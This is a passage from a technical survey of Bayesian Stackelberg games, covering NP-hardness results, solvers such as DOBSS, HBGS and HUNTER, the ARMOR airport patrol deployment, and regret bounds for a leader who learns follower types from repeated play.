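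Letchford and colleagues note that finding the best commitment is equivalent to linear programming even in zero-sum games, so we can't expect a method much simpler than linear programming.

### Why hidden types make it hard

With $K$ types, the same approach needs a linear program for every plan $(j_1,\dots,j_K)$:

$$\max_x\ \sum_k \mu_k\,u^L_k(x,j_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u^F_k(x,j_k)\ge u^F_k(x,j')\ \text{ for all } k \text{ and } j'.$$

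Each program is small, with $m$ variables and about $nK$ constraints, but there are $n^K$ of them. Five types with 30 actions each give 24.3 million programs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method avoids this kind of growth in every game.

Letchford and colleagues proved a stronger result with a construction that also shows where the difficulty comes from. They start from the NP-hard problem of finding the largest independent set in a network, which is the largest set of points with no two linked. For a network with $N$ points, they build a game with one follower type and one leader action per point, with all types equally likely. The follower chooses A or B, and the leader gets 1 for A and 0 for B. The follower type for point $v$ has the following payoffs.

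| Leader's action | Type $v$'s payoff from A | Type $v$'s payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| point $v$ itself | $N$ | 1 |
| a point linked to $v$ | 0 | $1+N^2$ |
| any other point | 0 | 1 |

Type $v$ chooses A only if the leader plays his point with probability at least $1/N$, because B always gives him at least 1. But if she also plays a linked point with probability $1/N$, B gives him at least $1+N$, which is more than A can give. Two linked types can therefore never both choose A. If she spreads her probability evenly over an independent set, every type in the set chooses A. For example, with three points in a row, she plays each end point with probability one half, and two of the three types choose A. Her best payoff is always the size of the largest independent set divided by $N$, so anyone who could find her best commitment quickly could also find the largest independent set quickly.

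Finding even a rough approximation to the largest independent set is NP-hard, and the construction carries this hardness over to the game. For any $\varepsilon>0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a payoff within a factor of $K^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best one, even when the follower has only two actions, unless P = NP.

When the leader's payoffs are never negative, she can easily guarantee at least $1/K$ of her optimal expected payoff, where $K$ is the number of follower types. She computes the best commitment against each type separately, evaluates each one against the full distribution of types, and keeps the best. This works because some type supplies at least $1/K$ of her expected payoff at the optimum. The commitment computed for that type earns at least as much from him, and the other types cannot reduce the total. The guarantee is weak, only 2% of the optimum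 with 50 types, but it is almost the best that a fast method can give for all games.

The leader's problem is even harder without a prior over follower types. She might then look for the commitment that maximizes her payoff against the worst type for her. Letchford and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish games where she can guarantee herself a payoff of 1 from games where she can guarantee only 0, even when the follower has just four actions.

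The leader may also know only a range for each of the follower's payoffs. In one of their examples, she gets 1 if she plays row 1 and he goes right, or if she plays row 2 and he goes left, and 0 otherwise. He wants the opposite outcomes and gets between 1 and 2 from each. If she plays row 1 with probability below one third, he is sure to go right, and she gets less than one third. If the probability is above two thirds, he is sure to go left, and she again gets less than one third. Between those probabilities he may go either way, so her safest choice is to play each row half the time, which guarantees her a payoff of one half. In larger games, finding the safest commitment against such ranges is again NP-hard.

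The leader can avoid this difficulty by using the randomised menus of the previous section. According to Gan and colleagues, the best randomised menu can be computed in polynomial time, while finding the best single commitment or the best menu without lotteries is APX-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than some fixed degree of accuracy unless P = NP. Lotteries help because they reduce the problem to a single linear program, whose size grows with $K^2$ instead of $n^K$. Let $z^k_{ij}=\pi_k(j)\,x^{k,j}_i$ be the probability that, after a report of type $k$, the leader recommends $j$ and plays $i$. Her payoff is linear in these probabilities. The honesty conditions contain maxima, but an extra variable, constrained to be at least as large as every term inside the maximum, can replace each one.

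### DOBSS

Most leaders in security cannot use such menus and need the best single commitment. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, wrote the problem as one mixed-integer program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), uses the types' separate payoff tables and never builds the table of plans.

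Let $q^k_j$ be 1 if type $k$ plays action $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a_k$ be the highest payoff that type $k$ can get. The natural objective is the sum of $\mu_k\,x_i\,q^k_j\,u^L_k(i,j)$ over all $i$, $j$ and $k$. It multiplies two unknowns, $x_i$ and $q^k_j$, and is therefore not linear. DOBSS replaces each product by a single variable, $z^k_{ij}=x_i\,q^k_j$, and solves

$$\max_{q,z,a}\ \sum_{k}\mu_k\sum_{i}\sum_{j}u^L_k(i,j)\,z^k_{ij}$$

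subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | For every | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_i\sum_j z^k_{ij}=1$ | $k$ | makes the $z^k_{ij}$ probabilities that add up to 1 |
| $\sum_j z^k_{ij}\le 1$ | $k$, $i$ | keeps each leader action's probability at or below 1 |
| $q^k_j\le\sum_i z^k_{ij}\le 1$ | $k$, $j$ | puts all of type $k$'s probability on the action he plays |
| $\sum_j q^k_j=1$ | $k$ | gives each type exactly one action |
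| $0\le a_k-\sum_i u^F_k(i,j)\sum_h z^k_{ih}\le(1-q^k_j)M$ | $k$, $j$ | makes that action a best response |
| $\sum_j z^k_{ij}=\sum_j z^1_{ij}$ | $k$, $i$ | makes the leader play the same strategy against every type |
| $0\le z^k_{ij}\le 1$, $\ q^k_j\in\{0,1\}$, $\ a_k$ any number | $k$, $i$, $j$ | sets the range of each variable |

The constraint with the large constant $M$ ensures that each follower type plays a best response. The inner sum $\sum_h z^k_{ih}$ is the probability $x_i$ of the leader's action $i$, so the middle expression is the difference between type $k$'s highest payoff $a_k$ and his payoff from $j$. The left inequality means that no action gives him more than $a_k$. If he plays $j$, then $q^k_j=1$, the right-hand side is zero, and $j$ must give him exactly $a_k$. For all other actions the right-hand side is $M$, which is too large for the inequality to have any effect.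 When two actions tie, either choice of $q^k_j$ is allowed, and the maximisation selects the one that is better for the leader, as the strong rule requires.

The constraint that links $z^k$ to $z^1$ makes the leader play the same strategy against every type, because she cannot see which type she faces. In the running example, the solution has $z=1/3$ for row 1 and $z=2/3$ for row 2, in the left column for type 0 and in the right column for type 1. Both types get 4 1/3, and the objective is 5 1/6, as before.

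Letchford and colleagues later gave a simpler program that does without $M$. They require that

$$\sum_i z^k_{ij}\,\big(u^F_k(i,j)-u^F_k(i,j')\big)\ge 0\qquad\text{for all } k,\ j \text{ and } j'.$$

If type $k$ does not play $j$, every term is zero and the condition holds. If he does, it means that $j$ gives him at least as high a payoff as $j'$.

DOBSS has $nK$ integer variables, and in the worst case a solver still has to go through $n^K$ combinations of them. But the linear programs it solves along the way have size about $mnK$, while the older method, applied to the table of plans, solves $n^K$ programs with $n^K$ constraints each. The solver can also usually rule out most of the combinations without examining them.

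Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a patrolling game. A security robot visits two houses in some order, and a robber who knows the probability of each route picks one house to rob. The earlier the robot reaches that house, the more likely it is to catch him. The robber types differ in how they value the goods and how much they fear being caught. The methods compared with DOBSS included the older one, which solves one linear program per plan, and MIP-Nash, a mixed-integer program that finds the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff. With two houses and 14 types, these two methods each took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second. With four houses, neither of the two could solve games with more than five types within the half-hour limit, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 400 seconds.

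The next fastest method was ASAP, an earlier heuristic that limits how finely the leader can randomise. It took 62% longer on average with five to seven houses, and in 12.5% to 20% of those games it wrongly reported that no solution existed.

The same tests give an idea of how much the leader gains by committing. With two or three houses, the best Bayes-Nash equilibrium earned the leader as much as the best commitment. With four houses, it earned almost 8% less on average over the games that MIP-Nash could solve.

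### The patrols at Los Angeles airport

DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, a system that Los Angeles International Airport used to randomise the checkpoints on its access roads and the routes of its dog patrols. In June 2008, when ARMOR had been in use for eight months, Jain, Pita and colleagues reported in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security* that the leader in this game had 784 actions and faced up to four types of attacker with eight actions each. DOBSS solved it in about 80 seconds. This is evidence that the method is practical, but the note does not measure whether the schedules deterred anyone, so it gives little evidence of how well the model fits real attackers.

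The airport game was small enough to list every leader action, but there are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 air marshals on 100 flights. Korzhyk and colleagues studied how to avoid listing every action when the attacker's payoffs are known. If each guard protects a single target, the program needs only the probability that each guard is at each target. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that randomizing over complete assignments can produce these probabilities.

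The shortcut can fail when a guard protects two targets at once, such as a marshal who flies out on one plane and back on another. Suppose flights A and B are outgoing and C and D are return flights. One marshal can fly A and C or B and D, and the other can fly A and D or B and C. If each marshal tosses a fair coin to choose, they always share one flight and leave another unguarded, even though the probabilities for each flight add up to 1. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that when marshals differ in this way, the best commitment is NP-hard to find even in a zero-sum game with a single type of attacker. It can be found in polynomial time when the marshals are interchangeable and each covers two flights.

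### Pruning the search

Later programs for games with many types use branch and bound to try to examine as few plans as possible. The search fixes the types' actions one at a time and, for each partial plan, calculates an upper bound on what the leader could still earn. If it has already found a commitment that earns her more than this bound, it skips every plan that extends the partial one.

In *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe (2011) presented HBGS, a program that splits the types into groups, solves the game for each group, and uses the results to rule out plans and bound the leader's payoff in the full game. If no commitment can make a type choose some action when he is the only type, none can do so in the full game, so the program discards every plan that assigns him that action. Ruling out two of ten actions for each of five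 types leaves 32,768 of 100,000 plans. For each remaining plan, the bound is the average over the types of the most the leader could earn from that type alone when he plays the action the plan assigns him.

In the running example, no commitment makes type 0 go right. The leader can earn at most 5 from type 0, and at most 5 from type 1 if he goes left or 5 1/3 if he goes right. The plan where type 1 goes right therefore has an upper bound of 5 1/6, and solving its linear program gives that value. The plan where both types go left has an upper bound of 5, so there is no need to solve its program.

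On random games with 6 types and 30 actions per player, HBGS took 231 seconds on average and DOBSS took 12,594. With 5 actions per player, HBGS solved games with 50 types in a little under an hour. Jain and colleagues also let the search stop early, once the best commitment found was provably within a chosen distance of the optimum. For 6 types and 50 actions, on a payoff scale of 100, a tolerance of 5 units cut the time from 43,727 seconds to 3,131. The leader's actual loss in payoff was below 2%. Letchford and colleagues' result rules out a fast method with such a guarantee for all games, so these savings depend on the games tested, which had random payoffs.

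A different bound made it possible to solve larger games. A general solver for DOBSS gets its bounds by letting the integer variables take fractional values, but Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, point out that these bounds are nearly useless. The cause is the constant $M$. With $q^k_j=0.9$, the constraint allows action $j$ to fall short of the best response by $0.1M$, enough to admit responses that no follower would choose.

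The program HUNTER treats the leader's payoff against each type as a function of her strategy and replaces it with its concave envelope, the lowest concave function that is never below it. The sum of the envelopes, weighted by the types' probabilities, is an upper bound on her payoff that one linear program can compute. In an example with two targets and one guard, type 1 has probability 0.84 and type 2 has probability 0.16. The linear program suggests guarding the first target with probability two thirds and gives a bound of 0.560, but the true payoff of that strategy is 0.506. The difference comes from type 2, against whom the leader's payoff is −1/3 at this strategy. His envelope is zero there because the strategy is a mixture of an even split, which earns 0.5 against him, and always guarding the first target, which earns −1. HUNTER then fixes type 2's action. The bound is 0.5 if he attacks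 the first target and 0.506 if he attacks the second. Neither exceeds the 0.506 the leader already has, so the search ends without fixing type 1's action.

With 5 actions per player and 50 types, HUNTER took 17.7 seconds on average, while neither DOBSS nor HBGS finished within an hour. With 200 types, HUNTER took about 20 minutes and visited about 5,300 partial plans, although there were more than $10^{139}$ complete plans. Such comparisons depend on the underlying software. Yin and Tambe say their timings for DOBSS and HBGS differ from those of Jain and colleagues because they used a different solver.

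HUNTER can also handle continuous uncertainty, such as when the leader knows only a distribution for the follower's payoffs, guards do not follow the schedule exactly, or the attacker misjudges the probabilities he observes. Yin and Tambe draw random samples from these distributions and treat each sample as an equally likely follower type. They tested this on 30 small security games in which execution and observation could each be off by up to 0.1 in probability. In all 30 games, HUNTER with 100 samples found better commitments than two methods designed to be robust to such errors. The average gain was less than one unit, while the values of the best solutions ranged from −26 to 17.

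### Best-response regions

Branch and bound can still take exponentially long in the worst case. We can tell which games are certain to be manageable by counting the leader's best-response regions. Her payoff is linear inside each region (see the previous section) and can jump only where some type switches its best response. A plan matters only if its region is nonempty, meaning that some commitment makes every type follow the plan. In most games with few leader actions, the great majority of plans have empty regions.

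When the leader has two actions, her strategy is a single probability $p$. The payoff of each follower action is linear in $p$, so a follower type with $n$ actions changes his best response at most $n-1$ times as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. With $K$ types, there are at most $K(n-1)$ switching points, which divide the interval into at most $K(n-1)+1$ regions. For 10 types with 5 actions each, that is at most 41 regions, compared with 9,765,625 plans that assign an action to each type. The leader can find an optimal commitment by solving one small linear program per region.

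When the leader has three actions, her mixed strategies form a triangle, and a follower type with two actions is indifferent between them along a straight line that may cross the triangle. Twenty such lines divide the triangle into at most 211 regions, while 20 types have over a million plans. In general, each type has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of actions, each with a flat boundary where he is indifferent. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a standard result from geometry to show that these boundaries create at most on the order of $K^m n^{2m}$ regions. For a fixed number $m$ of leader actions, this is polynomial in the number of types $K$ and follower actions $n$.

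Solving the game this way also requires finding the regions without checking every plan. Personnat and colleagues start from an arbitrary commitment and record each type's best response to it, which identifies the first region. They then change one type's action at a time and solve a small linear program to see whether any commitment produces the new combination. If one does, they add its region to the list and later explore its neighbours in the same way. The regions together cover the whole set of commitments, so the search can reach every region by crossing shared boundaries. A linear program for each region then gives the leader's best commitment there, and the best of these is her optimum.

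This is consistent with the hardness results, because the game built from a network has as many leader actions as types, so $m$ grows with the game. If the number of types is fixed instead, the number of linear programs, $n^K$ with one for each plan, is polynomial. The problem is therefore hard only when the numbers of leader actions and types both grow. The airport game has 784 leader actions, which allow far too many possible regions for the bound to be useful, but its four types with eight actions each have only 4,096 plans.

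The number of regions also stays manageable when the leader faces several followers, provided that each follower's payoff depends only on his own action and the leader's. Each follower adds his own boundaries, so ten followers with $K$ types each create as many boundaries as one follower with $10K$ types. Their types can combine in $K^{10}$ ways, but for a fixed $m$ the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of followers.

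## Learning the mix of types from followers who respond one round at a time

Every method in the previous section needs the prior. A leader who does not know how common each type is can learn this by playing the game many times. In each of $T$ rounds, she commits to a strategy $x_t$, chance draws a follower type from the same unknown distribution $\mu$, and the follower plays his best response. He is myopic, meaning that he cares only about his payoff in the current round. Letchford and colleagues justify this assumption by imagining a new follower in every round. A follower who expects to return may choose a worse action now to mislead her, as Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*.

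### Regret and feedback

A leader who is still learning will make some poor commitments, and regret measures what they cost her. Let $U(x)=\sum_k\mu_k\,u^L(x,j_k(x))$ be her expected payoff from committing to $x$, where $j_k(x)$ is type $k$'s best response, and let $x^*$ be her best commitment. Her regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=T\,U(x^*)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(x_t)\Big].$$

A leader who never learns loses about the same amount in every round, so her regret grows in proportion to $T$. A "no-regret" algorithm brings the average loss per round, $R_T/T$, to zero as $T$ grows. For most of the algorithms below, regret grows like $\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the total loss and halves the average.

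How fast the leader learns depends on what she sees after each round. With type feedback she sees the follower's type, and with action feedback she sees only his action. A ranger who arrests a poacher may learn which gang he belongs to, but a ranger who finds a snare learns only where a poacher struck. If the leader knows every type's payoffs, she learns at least as much from type feedback as from action feedback, because she can work out the action from the type, while an action may fit several types.

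### An example with two types

Take the game with which the report began, with the second type who always goes left. If the leader plays row 1 with probability $p$, type 1 goes right when $p\le 1/2$ and left otherwise, and her expected payoff is

$$U(p)=\begin{cases}1+p+2\mu_1 & \text{if } p\le 1/2,\\ 1+p & \text{if } p>1/2.\end{cases}$$

As before, the half-half mix beats row 1 if more than a quarter of followers are type 1. The leader knows all the payoffs but not this fraction, $\mu_1$.

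With type feedback, the leader only has to count how many followers of each type she has faced. In each round she plays the mixed strategy if at least a quarter of the followers so far were type 1, and row 1 otherwise. She learns the distribution of types equally fast whichever she plays.

With action feedback, she learns nothing from playing row 1, because both types go left. Only the mix (or another $p$ up to one half) separates them, but playing it may lower her payoff. If $\mu_1=0.1$, the mix earns her 0.3 less per round than row 1. After 100 rounds, she will have lost about 30 and seen about 10 followers go right, compared with about 25 if $\mu_1$ were one quarter. She can then switch to row 1 with some confidence.

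The example also shows why the leader's total loss can grow as $\sqrt T$. If $\mu_1$ differs from one quarter by $\delta$, she loses $2\delta$ in each round she makes the wrong choice, and she needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ rounds to find out which choice is wrong. With $\mu_1=0.24$, she loses only 0.02 a round but needs several thousand rounds to detect the mistake. The worst case is a $\delta$ of about $1/\sqrt T$, which she can barely detect by the end. She may then make the mistake in a large share of the $T$ rounds, for a total loss of order $\sqrt T$. Personnat and colleagues proved that no algorithm avoids this growth in every game, even with type feedback.

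### Why actions are enough when payoffs are known

When $p$ rises past one half in the example, the share of followers who go right falls from $\mu_1$ to zero, so the leader can learn how common type 1 is from the size of the drop. Letchford and colleagues extended this to any number of types. For each type, the leader computes two nearby commitments on opposite sides of a boundary where that type changes his action, chosen so that no other type changes his action between them. She plays each commitment for a long time. The share of followers who switch actions between the two is the probability of that type.

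The leader needs at most $2K$ commitments in all. The method cannot separate two types who always play the same action as each other, but their separate shares do not affect her choice. Letchford and colleagues count the commitments she has to try but not her losses while trying them, so their result does not bound her regret.

To keep regret low, the leader has to learn from commitments that are also worth playing. Let $v_k(x)=u^L(x,j_k(x))$ be her payoff from $x$ against type $k$. She can calculate these numbers for every $x$, because she knows the payoffs, and

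$$U(x)=\sum_{k}\mu_k\,v_k(x).$$

The leader's expected payoff jumps as $x$ crosses a boundary, but it is linear in the $K$ unknown type probabilities. The payoff she sees each round is a noisy reading of her average payoff across types, weighted by those probabilities, so she can learn from it without knowing which type she faced. In the example, the mixed strategy gives her $3.5$ against the first type and $1.5$ against the second. Row 1 gives her $2$ against both, so playing it reveals nothing about the probabilities.

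*Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to turn the leader's problem into a linear bandit, in which a player repeatedly picks from a list of options whose payoffs depend on a few unknown weights. In its algorithm for types drawn by chance, the leader keeps the set of all distributions $\mu$ that are plausible given her payoffs so far. Each round, she finds the commitment that would earn the most under the most favourable distribution in the set, plays it, and updates the set. In the example, she plays the mix until even the highest plausible $\mu_1$ is below one quarter. She then plays row 1 and stops learning, but by then further learning would not change her choice.

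In tests on small random games with four types and four actions per player, this method did better across 200 rounds than random play and an earlier algorithm. The number of commitments it must compare in each round can grow exponentially with the size of the game, as the hardness results in the previous section suggest.

### Types chosen by an adversary

In *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015), Balcan, Blum and colleagues let an adversary choose the attacker's type in each round of a security game, instead of drawing it at random. The leader therefore has no distribution to learn, and regret compares the leader's total payoff with what the best single commitment in hindsight would have achieved against the same types.

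If the leader always played the best commitment against the types seen so far, an adversary could predict her and send the type that hurts her most. To prevent this, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, have her add a random number of imaginary followers of each type to the record before she computes her commitment. With type feedback, her regret is then at most $2\sqrt{KT}$. She must still solve the NP-hard problem from the previous section in every round, so the method is practical only where a program such as DOBSS is fast enough.

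With action feedback, Balcan, Blum and colleagues reached regret of order $T^{2/3}$ using an algorithm that divides the rounds into blocks and sets aside some rounds in each block for exploration. The linear method of Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues reduces this to order $\sqrt T$, apart from a factor of $\log T$, because it uses every round both to explore and to gain utility. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, ignoring the log factor.

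Their method also allows for side information that both players see and that changes the payoffs from round to round, such as how crowded each part of an airport is. But Harris and colleagues proved in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024) that if an adversary chooses both the side information and the types, no algorithm can make the average loss go to zero. The later results therefore require one of the two to be random.

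The most recent improvement removes the $\log T$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, study a defender who faces several attackers at once. An adversary chooses the number of attackers, their types and how many targets each one hits. The defender sees only the combined attack, not which attacker hit which target, and her regret is still of order $\sqrt T$. They also proved that no algorithm for this model can achieve a lower order of regret.

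### Several followers at once

The number of type combinations grows very quickly with the number of followers. Ten followers with three types each have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations, and if their types are correlated, each combination has its own probability. Personnat and colleagues showed that the leader can ignore most of this detail. In each round, their algorithm for type feedback plays the best commitment against the combinations seen so far.

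This works because she can estimate her payoff well from a sample that is much too small to estimate the distribution. Her payoff is linear inside each best-response region, so she can estimate the payoff of every commitment in the region from the same moderately sized sample of rounds. The regret depends on the number of regions only through its logarithm, and with $N$ followers there are at most on the order of $N^mK^mn^{2m}$ regions. Adding followers therefore slows her learning very little if $m$ is small.

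For action feedback, Personnat and colleagues treat each region as a slot machine. Within a region, the chance of each combination of follower actions is the same for every commitment, so the leader can use what she sees after one commitment to estimate the payoffs of the others. She takes the highest estimated payoff in each region, adds a margin that shrinks as she spends more rounds there, and plays the region with the highest total.

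With the slot-machine method, the leader learns nothing about one region from rounds played in another. The linear method shares information across regions, but it has $K^N$ unknown weights. The slot-machine method is better when there are many followers and the leader has few actions.

The bounds below are for known payoffs and omit constants and logarithmic factors. Personnat and colleagues write $L$ for the number of leader actions, which is $m$ here.

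| Followers | Leader sees | Regret grows like | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, adversarial types | types | $\sqrt{KT}$ | Daskalakis and Syrgkanis |
| one, adversarial types | actions | $T^{2/3}$ | Balcan, Blum and colleagues |
| one, random types | actions | $K\sqrt T$ | Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues |
| one, adversarial types | actions | $K^{2.5}\sqrt T$ | Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues |
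| $N$, random and independent types | types | $\sqrt{\min\{m,NK\}\,T}$ | Personnat and colleagues |
| $N$, random and correlated types | types | $\sqrt{\min\{m,K^N\}\,T}$ | Personnat and colleagues |
| $N$, random types | actions | $\min\{K^N,\sqrt{m\,N^mK^mn^{2m}}\}\,\sqrt T$ | Personnat and colleagues |

For type feedback, the lower bound is $\sqrt{\min\{m,NK\}\,T}$, which matches the result for independent types. For action feedback, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide. Personnat and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm has regret of $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in $N$, $K$ and $m$.

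### Learning one follower's payoffs

All these methods require the leader to know the best-response regions, and hence the payoffs of every possible type. In security, that means knowing what each kind of attacker wants. Another line of work assumes the leader knows none of the follower's payoffs but faces a single type, so the same commitment always produces the same response.

When the leader has two actions, she can use binary search to find a value of $p$ where the follower's response switches. If the follower goes right at $p=0$ and left at $p=1$, she tries $p=0.5$, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, each round halving the interval that contains a switch. If each payoff takes $B$ bits to write, she needs a number of rounds proportional to $B$ to locate a switching point exactly.

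Letchford and colleagues extended this to more actions. The leader first commits at random until she has seen every action the follower plays in a region of reasonable size. She then picks a commitment that could still belong to the regions of two actions, observes the response, and repeatedly halves the segment between that commitment and one with a different response until she reaches a boundary. She repeats the search in a few directions around this point to find the whole boundary. She continues until no commitment could still belong to two regions, then solves one linear program per follower action to find her best commitment.

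The random search at the start can take a long time, since a region that covers a thousandth of the possible commitments takes about a thousand draws to hit. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) replaces much of this search by testing the corners of the region where an action could still be the best response. If the action is the best response at every corner, it is the best response throughout the region, because best-response regions are convex. If it isn't, the follower's response at a corner where it fails reveals another action.

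The method needs on the order of $mn^2B$ rounds plus one for each corner. The number of corners can grow exponentially when $m$ and $n$ grow together, and Peng and colleagues proved that in some games every method needs exponentially many rounds. In these games, an action that is very valuable to the leader is hidden in a tiny region near one of exponentially many corners, and testing near one corner gives no information about the others.

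Their algorithm also needs the follower to break ties in whatever way helps the search. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by testing points just inside the corners. It also limits the number of digits in the randomly chosen commitments, because a starting point extremely close to a boundary can make the halving exponentially long.

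None of this work accounts for the leader's losses during the search. Letchford and colleagues conceded that these losses may be too great in security, where a bad commitment can lead to a successful attack, and thought electronic commerce was a more promising application.

### When neither the payoffs nor the mix is known

If there are several types and the leader has type feedback, she can study each type separately. She repeats a commitment until the type she is studying turns up, which takes about $1/\mu_k$ rounds. A type with probability 0.001 would need about a thousand rounds for every test, even though he hardly affects her payoff. Bollini and colleagues therefore postpone rare types until the remaining errors are small enough for them to matter. Their algorithm has a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which starts at $1/K$, and repeats four steps:

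1. **Estimate the distribution.** The leader plays any commitment that she has not yet discarded for on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and counts the types. She keeps those whose observed share is at least $2\varepsilon$. With high probability, each of these has a true share of at least $\varepsilon$ and each of the others at most $3\varepsilon$.
2. **Map the regions.** For each type that she has just added, she finds the best-response regions with the method of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, but only among the commitments that remain.
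3. **Discard poor commitments.** She estimates her payoff from each remaining commitment, leaving out the rare types. She discards those that fall short of the best estimate by more than the possible error, which is proportional to $K\varepsilon$.
4. **Halve $\varepsilon$ and start again.**

In the two-type example, suppose she has estimated $\mu_1$ at 0.4 and found that type 1 switches at one half. Her estimated payoff is $1.8+p$ for $p$ up to one half and $1+p$ above it, so its highest value is 2.3, at $p=1/2$. If she allows for an error of 0.2, she keeps only the commitments with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5. She loses at most 0.2 a round by playing any of these, so she can sample for the longer time that the next, finer estimate requires.

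The regret bound comes from adding up the leader's losses over the repetitions. When $\varepsilon$ is small, counting types takes most of the rounds, because the number of rounds for mapping grows only like $1/\varepsilon$. Each repetition then lasts about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and the leader loses at most on the order of $K\varepsilon$ per round, or $K/\varepsilon$ per repetition. This bound doubles each time $\varepsilon$ halves, so it is largest for the last repetitions, when $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt T$. Bollini and colleagues prove a total regret bound of order $K^2\sqrt T$ for a fixed number of leader actions, plus a term that grows only with $\log^2T$.

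That second term can be very large because the bound for the mapping step contains the factor $K^{m+1}n^{2m+2}$. With three leader actions, three types and four follower actions, this factor is above five million. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem's guarantee is weak for a leader who plays only a few thousand rounds. The result by Peng and colleagues shows that some exponential growth in $m$ is unavoidable.

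### Why actions are not enough when payoffs are unknown

Without type feedback, repeating a commitment until a given type appears no longer works, and no other method works in every game. A game with two equally likely follower types shows why. The leader has two rows, and the follower can go left, middle or right. The leader gets 1 if the follower goes to the middle and 0 otherwise.

| | Type 1, left | Type 1, middle | Type 1, right | Type 2, left | Type 2, middle | Type 2, right |
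|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Row 2** | 0.4 | 0 | −0.401 | −0.401 | 0 | 0.4 |

Type 1 expects $0.4-p$ from left and $p-0.401$ from right, so he goes left when $p$ is below 0.4, right when it is above 0.401, and to the middle in between. Type 2 does the same with left and right swapped. Suppose the leader knows all of this except where the middle interval is, which could be any of the thousand intervals of width 0.001 between 0 and 1.

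With type feedback, where the leader sees the follower's type after each round, she finds the correct $p$ in about ten rounds. Her $p$ is too low if type 1 goes left or type 2 goes right, and too high otherwise, so she can halve the range of possible values each round.

With action feedback, she sees left half the time and right half the time whether $p$ is too low or too high, so a failed attempt rules out only the interval she tried, or two intervals if she chose their shared endpoint. She may need 500 attempts, and she earns nothing until one succeeds. If the payoffs had six decimals instead of three, she might need 500,000 attempts, while type feedback would still let her finish in about 20 rounds.

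Bollini and colleagues prove their lower bound with a two-dimensional construction. The leader has three actions, so her commitments form a triangle, which they divide into about $2^{2b}$ small triangles with sides of length $2^{-b}$. In one small triangle, all types play the only action that gives her any utility. Everywhere else, three equally likely types each play a different action that gives her none, so she sees each of these actions a third of the time whichever commitment she chooses there.

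A single commitment can test at most six small triangles, at a corner where they meet. If the number of rounds is one twenty-fourth of the number of triangles, the leader can test at most a quarter of them, so with probability at least three quarters she earns nothing. This argument applies to methods that don't randomise, when the hidden triangle is chosen at random. By Yao's principle, every randomised method does at least as badly in some game.

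A finer grid needs payoffs with more bits, so regret grows exponentially with the number of bits $B$ (which Bollini and colleagues call $L$). They state the bound as $2^{2B}$, or about $2^{64}$ for 32-bit payoffs. The growth is exponential, but that figure is probably too high, because each payoff in the proof can have a constant multiple of $b$ bits, and the constant is then dropped from the exponent.

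The theorem rules out regret that is polynomial in $B$, which is narrower than their conclusion that no-regret learning is impossible with action feedback. In the example with 1,000 intervals, the leader loses at most 500 in total, so her average loss still goes to zero if she plays long enough. With realistic numbers of bits, that may take more rounds than any leader will play.

The problem is hard only when the leader knows neither the payoffs nor which type is responding. If she knew the payoffs, she would know where the middle interval is. If there were only one type, she could tell from his action which way to move. Knowing the mix does not help her, since in the example she already knows that the types are equally likely.

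The example also depends on the two types being equally common, so that their responses cancel out. If nine followers in ten were type 1, the leader would see mostly left when $p$ is too low and mostly right when it is too high. About ten rounds at each commitment would then be enough to show which way to move $p$, and even with six-decimal payoffs she would find the interval in about 200 rounds. Each step takes more rounds as the shares get closer to equal, on the order of $1/\delta^2$ if type 1's share differs from one half by $\delta$.

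## A fixed hidden type and a follower who looks ahead

The learning methods of the previous section depend on myopic followers. Suppose instead that the leader faces one follower for all $T$ rounds. Chance draws his type once, before the first round, and he wants the highest total payoff over the whole game. He may then accept a lower payoff in one round if it makes her treat him better later.

The leader again commits first, this time to a dynamic policy. It assigns a mixed strategy $x(h)$ to every history $h=(j_1,\dots,j_{t-1})$ of the follower's past actions, and he sees all of it before round 1. Type $k$ therefore picks the sequence $j_1,\dots,j_T$ that maximises

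$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u^F_k\big(x(j_1,\dots,j_{t-1}),\,j_t\big).$$

A dynamic Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a leader's policy and the follower types' responses to it, where the policy maximises her expected total payoff given that every type responds in this way and breaks ties in her favour. The leader can always ignore the history and play her best one-round commitment in every round. The follower then gains nothing by pretending to be another type, so she earns her one-round payoff $T$ times. Albert and colleagues asked when another policy earns her more.

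### Selling to the same buyer every day

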